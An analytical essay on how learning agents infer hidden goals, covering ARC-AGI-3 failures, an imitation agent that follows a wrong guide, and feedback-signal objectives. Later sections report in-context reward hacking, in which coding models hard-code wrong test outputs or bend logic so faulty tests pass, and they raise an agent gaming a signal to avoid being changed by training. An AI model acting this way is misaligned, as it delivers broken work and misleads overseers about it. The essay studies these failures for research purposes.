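*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source environment that brings XLand's system of goals and rules to a simple grid world. In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the goal nor the rules. In one task, it must put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns both into a red circle, and then put the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle makes the task unsolvable until the next reset. The agent must discover all of this from what happens on the grid and from its rewards.

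A single reward is then much weaker evidence. Suppose an agent puts the red circle beside the green one and gets a reward. The goal might be to bring those two circles together, to put the red circle down anywhere, or just to stand next to the green circle. The agent could rule out the second possibility by dropping the red circle somewhere else in the next episode. Failures are ambiguous too. If the agent puts two objects together and nothing happens, the pair may be irrelevant to the goal, or it may be the right pair but an earlier step is missing.

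Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent on sets of a million tasks and tested it over 25 episodes per task. Its performance was far from optimal, especially on the tasks it found hardest. On the most varied set, it was still far from optimal after a trillion training steps. They also tested the agent on types of goal they had removed from training. It did much worse on these than on familiar types, even in the simplest set, where the agent doesn't have to make any of the objects in the goal.

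The Bayesian account would predict this gap, since a goal that never occurred in training has a prior of zero. But the gap could also come from a lack of skill, because an agent that has never practised a type of goal may be bad at reaching it even after working out what it is. In another experiment, Nikulin and colleagues showed the agent both the goal and the rules. It solved simple new tasks, though not optimally, and earned almost no reward on the hardest fifth. Hidden goals therefore can't be the only difficulty, although the two experiments used different training set-ups and their scores aren't directly comparable.

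*XLand-100B* (2024) later used the environment to build a large dataset for in-context reinforcement learning, in which both rewards and dynamics vary between tasks. Learning from recorded data raises the same problem that Dorfman and colleagues found on the semi-circle. A learner can tell one goal from another only if the logs include enough unrewarded attempts.

### Games with no instructions

The best-known test with hidden goals is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games for people and AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, developed it. Players are "never told the objective nor provided instructions" (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so they have to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning.

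A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and clicks on cells. Nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player meets its win condition. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements.

The designers tried to keep out anything a player could recognise from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they are designed not to resemble existing video games. Their public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might hint at the goal. Players can rely only on basic ideas such as gravity, symmetry, that objects persist, and that some things pursue goals. Automated tests check that a million random actions don't win any level after the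 first.

| Environment | Goal | Rules of the world | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand (2021) | Stated | The same physics in every task | The agent must recognise it |
| XLand 2.0, used for AdA | Stated | Partly or wholly hidden | Reward at each step |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Hidden | Hidden | Reward |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden | Hidden | The level ends |

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives the score for a completed level as (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15, where h is the number of actions people typically need and a is the number the system needs. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. An unfinished level scores zero, and level k has weight k. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so winning only the first level at human speed gives 1/21,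 or about 5%. A system can win several levels and still score below 1%.

Unlike AdA, most systems that attempt these games are general language models with no dedicated training environment. Their prior over goals comes from all of their training.

### A level won on a wrong theory

In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two models from that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). For each game, ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy and had coding agents compare the model's reasoning with it, and a person checked the results. Three kinds of failure were common.

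Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into the solution, which was to rotate the container the right way and dip it to reproduce a target picture.

Models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which requires matching a key to a goal, as if it were the brick-breaking game Breakout. ARC Prize treats this as a problem of abstraction, but it is also an example of a strong prior. A familiar game has its own win condition, so a model that sees a resemblance can adopt that objective even when nothing in the new game supports it.

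The last kind of failure was winning a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. This belief was wrong, but acting on it was enough to win the level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. By then, Opus had settled on the theory "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. Its score for the game was 2.04%.

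The win should not have made Opus more confident in its theory relative to the true one. Like another rewarded yellow cube, the win fits both theories equally well, because the same 37 actions win the level under either. It is evidence against theories under which those actions would have failed. If Opus had never thought of the true rule, its own theory could have been the only one it had left. That would explain why it became more confident, even if it weighed the evidence correctly.

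Opus's mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of how the game works than a wrong goal, because the targets did matter and Opus was wrong about what clicking does. But these errors are hard to tell apart when the goal is hidden. "Click each target to fill it" combines an assumption about how to win with one about what a click does, and an observer sees only the clicks.

GPT-5.5 failed in almost the opposite way. It correctly identified ka59's two target outlines and its second character, but never settled on a plan that used them. In another game, ar25, it identified the mirror effect that was key to the puzzle, but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. In Bayesian terms, GPT-5.5 spread its probability over too many theories, whereas Opus put too much on one. The comparison is a little uneven, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test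 and ARC Prize had to use a different set-up to obtain it.

### One action, two explanations

Aioanei and colleagues studied how players handle a success that has two possible explanations. They compared recordings of people playing LS20 (the game that GPT-5.5 mistook for Breakout) with attempts by a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

In LS20, the player has to reach a goal that opens only if a "key", a figure in the corner of the screen, matches the goal's figure. The key can take 96 forms, which combine six shapes, four colours and four orientations. Certain floor tiles change one of these properties. On the first level, the player needs to step once on a white plus, which rotates the key. The key then matches, and the screen flashes.

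A player who doesn't know the rules could explain the flash in at least two ways. Stepping on the plus may have turned the key, or the player may have collected the plus, which unlocked the goal. Both explanations predict that the goal will now open, so going there wins the level without revealing which is right. Stepping on the plus again would reveal it, because if the plus turns the key, the key will no longer match the goal.

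In one session that Aioanei and colleagues describe in detail, a person made the match, paused for 3.6 seconds, stepped on the plus again two moves later and lost the match. The model also registered the flash, but it treated the plus as collected and headed for the goal. It identified the mistake several replies later, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected". The model could therefore revise a theory, but it had made no special effort to test this one.

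People turned the key again before entering the goal in 9 of 18 recordings, and the model did so in 1 of 4 full-length attempts. This is weak evidence for a difference, because a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 37% of the time if people and the model were equally likely to repeat the action.

Another comparison in the same paper points the other way. Among six people who completed every level, five turned the key exactly once on the first level. In three of its four published attempts, the model turned it at least five times, in two cases because it had mistaken the match between key and goal for the end of the level. Repeating an action isn't always a test, and Aioanei and colleagues say that the recordings don't establish anyone's motive. A person might step on the tile again out of curiosity or by accident.

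The researchers found better evidence that the model neglects tests in 50 attempts that had stalled on a level. The model had stated a rule in all 50. It tested the rule properly before relying on it in 11, partly in 25, and not at all in 14. In 32 attempts, it carried on despite evidence against what it was doing. However, these judgements came from AI readers, which weren't very consistent. When the researchers had 32 of the 50 attempts read again, the number judged to include a proper test rose from 8 to 21.

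A test can be worthwhile even when the player is almost certain to win the current level, because the result can help on later levels. LS20 has seven levels, with weights that add up to 28. A player who lost all credit for the first level by running extra experiments would lose less than 4% of the game's score. If the player's theory is wrong, fails on the second level and is never corrected, the loss is more than 96%.

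Tests also take time, and more of them don't necessarily help. Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of careful checking. It then checked 82% of its stated rules against the record of the game, up from 18%, but completed only 55 levels over the same 30 games, down from 141. This doesn't show that checking itself was harmful, because the model's replies had become more than three times as long and each game had a time limit. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when a check was unnecessary.

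A single failed run, such as the one described for ka59, shows how a model can go wrong, but not that it will go wrong every time. In the same study, the researchers restored four failed attempts at a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each, without help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations.

### From below 1% to 100%

By 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had raised the highest score to 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100% with the second kind of software.

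The difference between Astra's two scores comes from memory. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative also preserves the reasoning behind its earlier moves and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on what it has already worked out. With the standard software, Astra is in a similar position to an RL² agent that loses part of its hidden state during a lifetime, and with it some of its evidence about the task. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning kept, that model solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game that Opus 4.7 had failed to complete.

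In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of the software contributes. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, starting from the official set-up, which presents each screen as a grid of numbers. The changes in the table are cumulative from top to bottom.

| Change to the software | Score |
|---|---|
| Official set-up | 13.33 |
| Show images instead of number grids | 47.32 |
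| Allow more actions and time | 51.66 |
| Keep one continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Add notes and advice to build a revisable model of the game | 70.05 |
| Let the model look back at every earlier screen | 94.10 |
| Let it read exact pixel values | 99.00 |

Without retraining, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 with the complete system, compared with 40.68 in the official set-up, and used 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. Developers can study these public games in advance, so the results are less convincing than scores on ARC Prize's restricted set. But they suggest that many failures in the official set-up came from poor perception and memory, so low scores are weak evidence about the goals a model would infer if it could see and remember everything.

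Smaller systems have improved as well. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required entries to run offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winner on these games, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system tests hypotheses about a game with short runs of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Recording the rejected hypotheses is useful because the system can otherwise return to one after the evidence against it has dropped out of the context window.

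### What a perfect score settles

An AI system can now work out both the rules and the aim of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people. In tests that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it can't have been trying everything. A perfect score also requires theories that hold on later levels, where mistakes that didn't matter on the first level often become apparent, as happened to Opus in ka59. The cause of that failure, whatever it was, isn't a permanent limit of language models.

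Part of this success probably comes from a good prior. The designers made sure that people could solve the games, and at least two people without special training have solved each one. A game's objects and layout must therefore hint at its goal, for example with an outline the same shape as a movable block. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human work may be good at guessing what a puzzle designer intended. XLand-MiniGrid draws its goals at random, so an agent there gets no such help. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't separate the ability to guess a goal from the ability to test that guess, and only the second would help with a goal that no person would expect.

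ARC Prize describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Each level has a fixed win condition, and the player finds out immediately when it has met it. A player with the wrong idea of the goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to reconsider. Similarly, when the yellow-cube agent can see its rewards, one low-reward episode is enough to correct it. An agent can therefore score highly in these conditions even if its first guess about the goal was wrong.

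People who give an agent a task in ordinary life often don't provide a signal like this. If an assistant sorts a folder of files by date when its user wanted them sorted by project, there is no next level whose appearance would show whether it guessed correctly. It may just stop, treating the task as done. The result then depends on the agent's first guess and on whether it notices that another reading was possible.

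A small change to the games could test this. After several levels that fit two goals equally well, a level could offer an exit for each goal, and the test software could record which exit the model took without revealing whether it was correct. Repeating this with many pairs of goals would measure the model's prior over goals, whereas the current score measures how quickly the model can recover from a bad prior.

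## Following a cue that stood for the goal in training

In 2022, DeepMind researchers described an agent that had learned in training to follow a guide that was always right. It kept following even when the guide was wrong, although it could observe its own penalties. Those penalties gave it a reason to reconsider its goal at nearly every step, much as being stuck on a level of ARC-AGI-3 gives a player a reason to reconsider what the goal is.

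### An agent that learns by watching

The agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) moves around a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward by visiting several coloured spheres in a certain cyclic order. The environment draws this order at random for each lifetime and never reveals it. The first sphere the agent enters always gives a reward of 1. After that, a sphere gives 1 if it comes next in the order and −1 if it doesn't, and a mistake restarts the sequence from the sphere just entered. The reverse order gives the same rewards, so with five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

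During training, a scripted bot visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent can see where the bot goes, but not its actions or rewards. As in RL², the agent's recurrent network also receives the agent's own reward from the previous step.

At each of the 1,800 steps in a lifetime, the bot could vanish or reappear. The probability varied between 2 in 1,800 and 40 in 1,800, or about 2 to 40 switches per lifetime on average. This "expert dropout" gave the agent a reason to remember the route. Agents that trained with a permanently visible bot learned to follow it, but couldn't continue once it had gone. Agents that trained with no bot scored zero and learned to avoid the spheres.

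The researchers measured how much an agent gains from its guide by comparing its score when the guide is present throughout (A_full), for the first half only (A_half), and never (A_solo). If E is the guide's own score, the measure is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent scores about 0 if it ignores the guide, about 0.75 if it follows perfectly but remembers nothing, and about 1 if it follows perfectly and remembers the route.

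In a small, flat world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 during training, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept rising. By then, the agent could find the order on its own by trying spheres and using the results. The researchers kept their main agent from reaching this stage because they wanted an agent that learns from others. Their curriculum made the tasks harder when the measure went above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, so that following the guide stayed worthwhile.

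The resulting agent can't solve the task alone, but it copies its guide faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit it completed went in the direction the guide had shown, although the reverse direction would have earned the same reward. It also scored 0.85 on the measure with a recording of a human player as its guide, in new four-sphere worlds without obstacles.

### A guide that is always wrong

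With the original expert bot, the trained agent does about as well as the expert. Shah and colleagues replaced that bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order, and the agent followed it. In this test, which used five spheres and 100 random seeds, the agent earned what they call "significant negative reward". An agent that moves at random or does nothing usually earns 0 or 1 on this task.

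DeepMind (2022) describes this failure as behaviour "that we didn't design", and *more examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that it arose without the researchers trying to elicit it.

The penalties gave the agent enough information to work out the right order. Suppose the rewarded cycle is A-B-C-D-E. An anti-expert can go from A to C, E, B and then D, so that every move is a mistake. There are 12 possible cycles, ignoring direction. The penalty at C rules out the six in which A and C are neighbours. The penalty at E leaves two cycles, and the penalty at B leaves only the right one. After following the anti-expert to four spheres, an ideal reasoner could leave it and earn a reward at every sphere from then on.

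Bhoopchand and colleagues had already recorded similar behaviour in single lifetimes. When the bot showed a wrong route for the first half of a lifetime and then vanished, the agent repeated that route on its own. The agent also followed the bot onto a wrong route after the bot had shown the right one for 900 steps.

### Why the penalties had so little effect

The journal version of the work, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), calls the failure unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. The Bayesian account fills in the steps:

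1. In every training lifetime, the guide's order was a rewarded order. Tasks with a wrong guide had a prior of zero, so their posterior would stay at zero whatever the agent observed.
2. While the guide was visible, checking its route against the rewards could gain the agent nothing. Trying a different sphere would usually have cost it a point.
3. Penalties still occurred in training, presumably when the agent blundered into a wrong sphere on its way to the right one. The best response was to get back behind the guide.
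4. With an anti-expert, the agent gets a penalty at nearly every sphere. The closest match in its training is a lifetime in which it has strayed from a reliable guide, and there it paid to keep following.

The last step is a guess about how the network generalises and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. If none of the training tasks could have produced a history, the rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. The account therefore explains why training did nothing to prevent the failure, but a network with different biases might have learned to distrust a guide after repeated penalties.

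The agent had no reason to consider that the guide might be wrong. Suppose the guide had been wrong in 1% of training lifetimes, and that penalties had followed 5% of moves made while following a correct guide and nearly all moves made while following a wrong one. Two penalties in a row would have made a wrong guide the more likely explanation.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose, but do not show, that training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, would teach the agent whom to copy and when to explore alone. Earlier work on a 2D version of the task suggests that merely imperfect experts may not be enough. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse and colleagues, 2020), agents trained alongside imperfect experts did better than agents trained alone, but they outperformed those experts in only one of five training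 runs. Following a mediocre guide can still be better than guessing, so for an agent to learn when to stop following, its training probably has to include guides bad enough that ignoring them brings more reward.

Designers can also build distrust into the learning algorithm. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents that learn as a group recommend actions to one another. Each agent treats choosing whose advice to trust as a bandit problem with rewards that change over time, so a peer whose advice turns out badly can lose influence.

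### Wrong goal, wrong belief or unused reward

By the behavioural definition, the agent's inferred objective is to follow its partner. At least three explanations fit that behaviour:

- Copying the guide has become the agent's goal.
- The agent is still pursuing the rewarded order, but it wrongly believes that the guide is showing it.
- The agent never learned to treat a penalty as evidence about the order.

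All three explain why the agent repeats a wrong route after the guide has left. The lifetime in which the guide switched from a right route to a wrong one is more informative. The agent had already earned rewards on the right route, and in a similar lifetime where the guide vanished, it continued on that route from memory. So it probably still remembered the right route when it followed the guide onto the wrong one. A false belief could explain this only if the agent trusted the guide over both its memory and its rewards, which is possible because the guide had never contradicted either in training.

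Some evidence suggests that the agent doesn't use reward to find the order. It can't solve the task alone, and its curriculum kept it from reaching the stage at which simpler agents learned to experiment. One of its neurons also became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the sphere gave a positive reward. This is weak evidence, since other neurons could track reward.

If copying is the goal, it's also unclear what the agent copies. It might be a path across the landscape or a sequence of spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the guide disappears. The agent isn't copying the guide's exact movements, because it could still work out and remember the right route when those movements were up to 30% noise.

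An experiment to separate the three explanations could pair an anti-expert with an agent that has learned to find the order on its own, since such an agent demonstrably uses reward as evidence. If this agent stopped following the anti-expert after a few penalties, that would suggest the original agent failed because it had never learned to use reward as evidence.

If the agent kept following the anti-expert, the experimenter could hide the anti-expert, let the agent find the right order by trial and error, and then bring the anti-expert back without changing the order. If the agent had only been mistaken about the anti-expert, it would now have good reason to ignore it. Going back to following despite what it had just learned would suggest that its goal was to copy. The experimenter could then hide the anti-expert again to check that the agent hadn't forgotten the order.

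An easier test would use the original agent and change only the reward signal fed into its network. If the agent behaved the same way when its reward input showed only penalties for following a correct guide, it would not be using those penalties to judge the guide.

The right remedy depends on the answer. An agent that hasn't learned to use reward would benefit from practice at finding the order on its own, but that practice might do nothing for an agent whose goal is to copy. The copying agent would need training tasks in which copying loses reward.

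### A question before every answer

A step that always comes before success can mislead an agent, just as a guide can. The language model Gopher asked "What's 6?" before evaluating 6 + 2, after seeing ten dialogues in which questions always came before the answer. Testing it on an expression with no unknowns was the only way to tell whether it had learned to ask for what it needed or to always ask at least one question.

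Gopher had received no penalty it could have learned from, unlike the agent with the anti-expert, but the written instruction in its prompt should have stopped it from asking the question.

Gopher may also have simply continued a pattern, since the computer's first line was a question in every example, rather than pursued a goal of asking questions. To test this, an experimenter could keep two unknowns in each example but have the computer make a remark before asking about them. If Gopher then opened with a remark and went straight to the answer for 6 + 2, the position of the question would explain the original behaviour. The more practical remedy is to include an example with no unknowns, although Si and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model may not make full use of it.

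### When an agent's own actions become the cue

Imitation can mislead an agent even when every demonstration is correct. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn to predict an expert's actions and then take the actions they predict. The expert knows which task it is in, so its actions are evidence about the task. But the agent may also treat its own actions as evidence, as if the expert had chosen them, when it chose them without knowing the task.

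In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, without information about where the prize is, it picks at random. If it then treats its choice as the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the box it picked contains the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

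Let θ be the task, a the action and o the result. Someone watching the expert should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

An agent that chose the action without knowing θ should leave out the middle term:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, so only the action's results count as evidence. An ideal RL² agent already treats its actions this way, because its own choices cancel out of the posterior.

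The error can be strong enough to make an agent more confident in a choice that just failed. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an agent using this model plays machine 3 and gets nothing. The lack of a payout should divide the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the agent also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds that machine 3 is best, even though the agent just lost on it.

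The agent played three runs of 20 rounds with each method. Machine 1 was always the best. When the agent counted its own actions as evidence, it settled on machine 1 in one run and mostly played a wrong machine in the other two. In one of those two, it played machine 3 for 19 rounds, won five times and never tried machine 1. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and chose machine 1 in 14 of the last 15 rounds across the three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the agent got stuck.

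A yellow-cube agent could fail in the same way if it had trained on records of experts who knew the rule. It would first go to the ball with probability 0.9 or the cube with probability 0.1, and would then treat its own choice as proof of the rule. If it saw no more rewards, it would choose the same object for the rest of the lifetime and have no reason to read a sign that showed the real rule.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the agent predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own action. The expert, who knows the task, then reveals what it would have done. The training program penalises the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the lifetime continues from the action the agent took. The agent therefore learns what an expert would do after actions that the agent chose without knowing the task.

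This requires an expert who can respond during training, because recorded demonstrations aren't enough in general. If the agent's action differs from the one in the recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a different task. More recordings don't solve this, because in all of them the expert's actions depended on knowledge the agent lacks. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

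A language model can make the same error because its earlier replies become part of the text it conditions on. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when the customer asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the model treating its own replies as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and potentially large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't get more information.

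Their analysis applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Training that rewards a model for the results of its own actions, like the game training that Lin and colleagues used, should reduce the problem, because a model that mistakes its guesses for facts loses reward when they are wrong. But this works only if the training tasks include enough cases where a confident first guess is wrong.

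## Taking the feedback signal itself as the goal

An agent that can see its reward may ignore it, as the agent with the anti-expert did. It may also make the opposite mistake and pursue a high reward reading instead of the task the reading is supposed to measure.

### Two objectives with identical training scores

An RL² agent's training program both adjusts the weights using the task's reward function, R, and shows the agent a reward at each step, which we can call the observed reward, r̃ₜ. The agent could then have either of two objectives:

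- **The task objective** is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ).
- **The signal objective** is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ r̃ₜ.

In training, the feedback signal r̃ₜ always equals the task reward R(sₜ, aₜ), so every policy earns the same under both objectives and the outer loop can't select for one over the other. The objectives lead to different behaviour only when the two values differ and the agent can tell that they do.

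| Situation | Agent with the task objective | Agent with the signal objective |
|---|---|---|
| The observed reward is right | Does the task | Does the task |
| It is wrong, and the agent can't tell | Follows the observed reward | Follows the observed reward |
| It is wrong, and the agent knows the real task | Does the task | Follows the observed reward |
| The agent can raise it without doing the task | Does the task | Raises it |
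| The agent no longer receives it | Acts on its best guess about the task | Has nothing definite to pursue |

Suppose someone reverses the yellow-cube agent's reward input after the first episode of a lifetime in which yellow things are rewarded. The agent touches the ball, earns 1 and sees 0. It then switches to the cube, sees 1, and stays with the cube for the rest of the lifetime, earning nothing. An agent that pursued the signal would do this, but so would an agent that pursued only the task, because in training a 0 for the ball always meant that cubes were the rewarded objects.

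### Changing the observed reward after training

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), proposed a test of this kind. The experimenter trains an agent that has a memory and sees its reward from the previous step, then alters the observed reward after training. The experimenter then measures how far the agent keeps optimising the old reward and how far it switches to the new one. Hubinger suggested comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance the reward for each available action.

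In a reply to a comment, Hubinger explained that if training has written the goal into the agent's weights, the agent should either keep optimising the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. If the weights instead direct the agent to a goal it finds in its surroundings, it should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one. Even in that second case, the agent might follow the signal either because the signal defines its goal or because following it is a way to avoid being changed by training.

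The test of altering reward readings is easiest to interpret for an agent trained on one task, because it has only one old reward it could keep pursuing. A meta-RL agent has been trained on many tasks. If another training task would have produced the altered readings, the agent's history is identical to one from that task, and a fixed network has to respond to both in the same way. A competent agent will then optimise the new reward, whatever its objective. To distinguish between possible objectives, the experimenter would have to reward something that no training task rewarded, such as touching a blank wall. If the agent kept returning to the wall, it would have learned a general habit of repeating whatever raised its reading, whereas ignoring the wall would mean it had internalised a narrower set of possible goals.

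Some evidence of the general habit comes from a 2023 experiment by Laskin and colleagues, cited in *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025). Agents in the experiment improved on new bandit problems whose best machines were the opposite of those in training. The rewards were genuine, but an agent can't distinguish a new task from an old task with an altered signal. So even an agent that returned to the wall could be pursuing what it took to be a new kind of task.

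Nobody seems to have published Hubinger's exact test on a meta-RL agent. The closest experiment is in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which uses DPT, the transformer trained to predict the best action. An attacker tries to reduce the agent's true reward by replacing the observed reward with a false one at a fraction ε of the steps. The attacker is penalized for changing the rewards too much. The agent isn't told whether anyone is changing them.

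Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on average and another pays 0.4, but an attacker adds 1 to the second machine's observed payout one time in five. Its observed average is then 0.6, so an agent that trusts the observed payouts will prefer the worse machine. To prevent this, Sasnauskas and colleagues trained an agent to predict the truly best action from the falsified history, and trained an attacker alongside it for each training task. In bandit problems with a learned attacker, the agent did significantly better than standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards.

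So a meta-trained agent can learn to treat its observed reward as fallible evidence if its training includes false rewards and the training program has access to the true ones. The experiment is weaker evidence about which objective an ordinary RL² agent has, because the attacker wasn't steering the agent towards any particular alternative goal, and DPT learns from labelled actions, so its training never favoured high observed rewards in themselves.

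### Learning from scores in a prompt

Language models can use rewards given in their prompts without RL²-style training. Song and colleagues gave models the same task over many rounds. Each prompt contained the task, the model's earlier answers, and numbers labelled "Reward". It also contained an instruction to try something new, to build on the best answers so far, or to choose between the two.

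One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 problems in a single attempt. When it alternated between exploring and building on its best answers, it solved 90% at least once in 50 scored attempts, compared with 49% when picking the best of many independent attempts. The scores were GPT-4.1's own estimates of whether it could still reach 24 with the remaining numbers.

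In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments described in text, the method using scored attempts did about 20% better than the other methods. On AIME mathematics competition problems, it raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B from 22.5% to 46.7%. Most of that gain didn't depend on numerical scores, since a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words reached 43.3%.

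Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every score to zero, so the values of the scores mattered. They also examined attention heads, the components that control how much the network draws on each part of the text. In Qwen3-32B, 29% of the heads they examined gave significantly more or less weight to answers with high scores, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is evidence that the model distinguishes good scores from bad ones, but not that a good score is its goal, because a model trying to do the task would also need to identify which answers had worked.

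In another experiment, the signal was clearly useful evidence. The model had to write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and its score measured how much of the real abstract's wording it had recovered. Independent attempts and written self-criticism soon stopped helping, but scored attempts kept improving over 200 rounds. The model couldn't have known the wording in advance, so following the score was the only way to do the task.

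### Fitting code to wrong tests

The same responsiveness does harm when the feedback is wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied this in 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the correct outputs of two visible tests, which made both tests wrong. The model wrote a program, then revised it up to eight times, each time after seeing the result of one failing visible test. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

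All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than before. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the model adapts to faulty feedback during use and not during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues sorted the damage into three main types, with GPT-5 labelling most of the cases:

- **Hard coding:** the program gets a special case that returns the wrong test's expected output.
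- **Logic overfitting:** the model bends a general rule in the program until the wrong test passes.
- **Semantic drift:** the revised program breaks the problem's stated requirements or solves a different problem.

Semantic drift was the most common type for most models, at 40% to 70% of cases. GPT-5 tended to fit whichever test it had seen last, and often reversed a bad revision when a correct test followed. It made 879 bad revisions across 30 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 698 across 57 problems, and its errors more often accumulated.

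The researchers also counted bad revisions by two small open models before and after reinforcement learning on programming problems.

| Model | Before training | After training with correct tests | After training that included wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

A model that solves more problems has more correct programs to break, but this can't explain most of the increase in Qwen3's bad revisions. They nearly quadrupled after training, while the share of problems the model solved by the last round, measured on a larger set of unaltered problems, rose only from 47.4% to 56.9%.

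Training rewarded the models only for passing the hidden tests, but the visible tests were always right, so relying on them increased the reward. The models therefore learned to trust the visible tests, much as the imitating agent learned to rely on its guide. When the researchers added several thousand training examples with wrong tests, Qwen3 learned to resist them. On the altered problems, its success rate rose by 2.8 points over eight rounds of revision to 50.5%, whereas the version trained only with correct tests fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. However, the version trained with some wrong tests did slightly worse on a separate benchmark where the feedback was accurate.

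### When following feedback is sound inference

Changing a correct program after a failed test can be reasonable. Suppose a model is 90% sure its program is correct, a wrong program fails any given test half the time, and a correct program fails only if the test is wrong. If 1% of tests are wrong, the odds that the program is wrong after one failure are 0.1 × 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.01, a probability of about 85%. The model should look for a mistake, and it may well conclude that it misread the problem. If 20% of tests are wrong, the same failure means only a 22% chance that the program is wrong.

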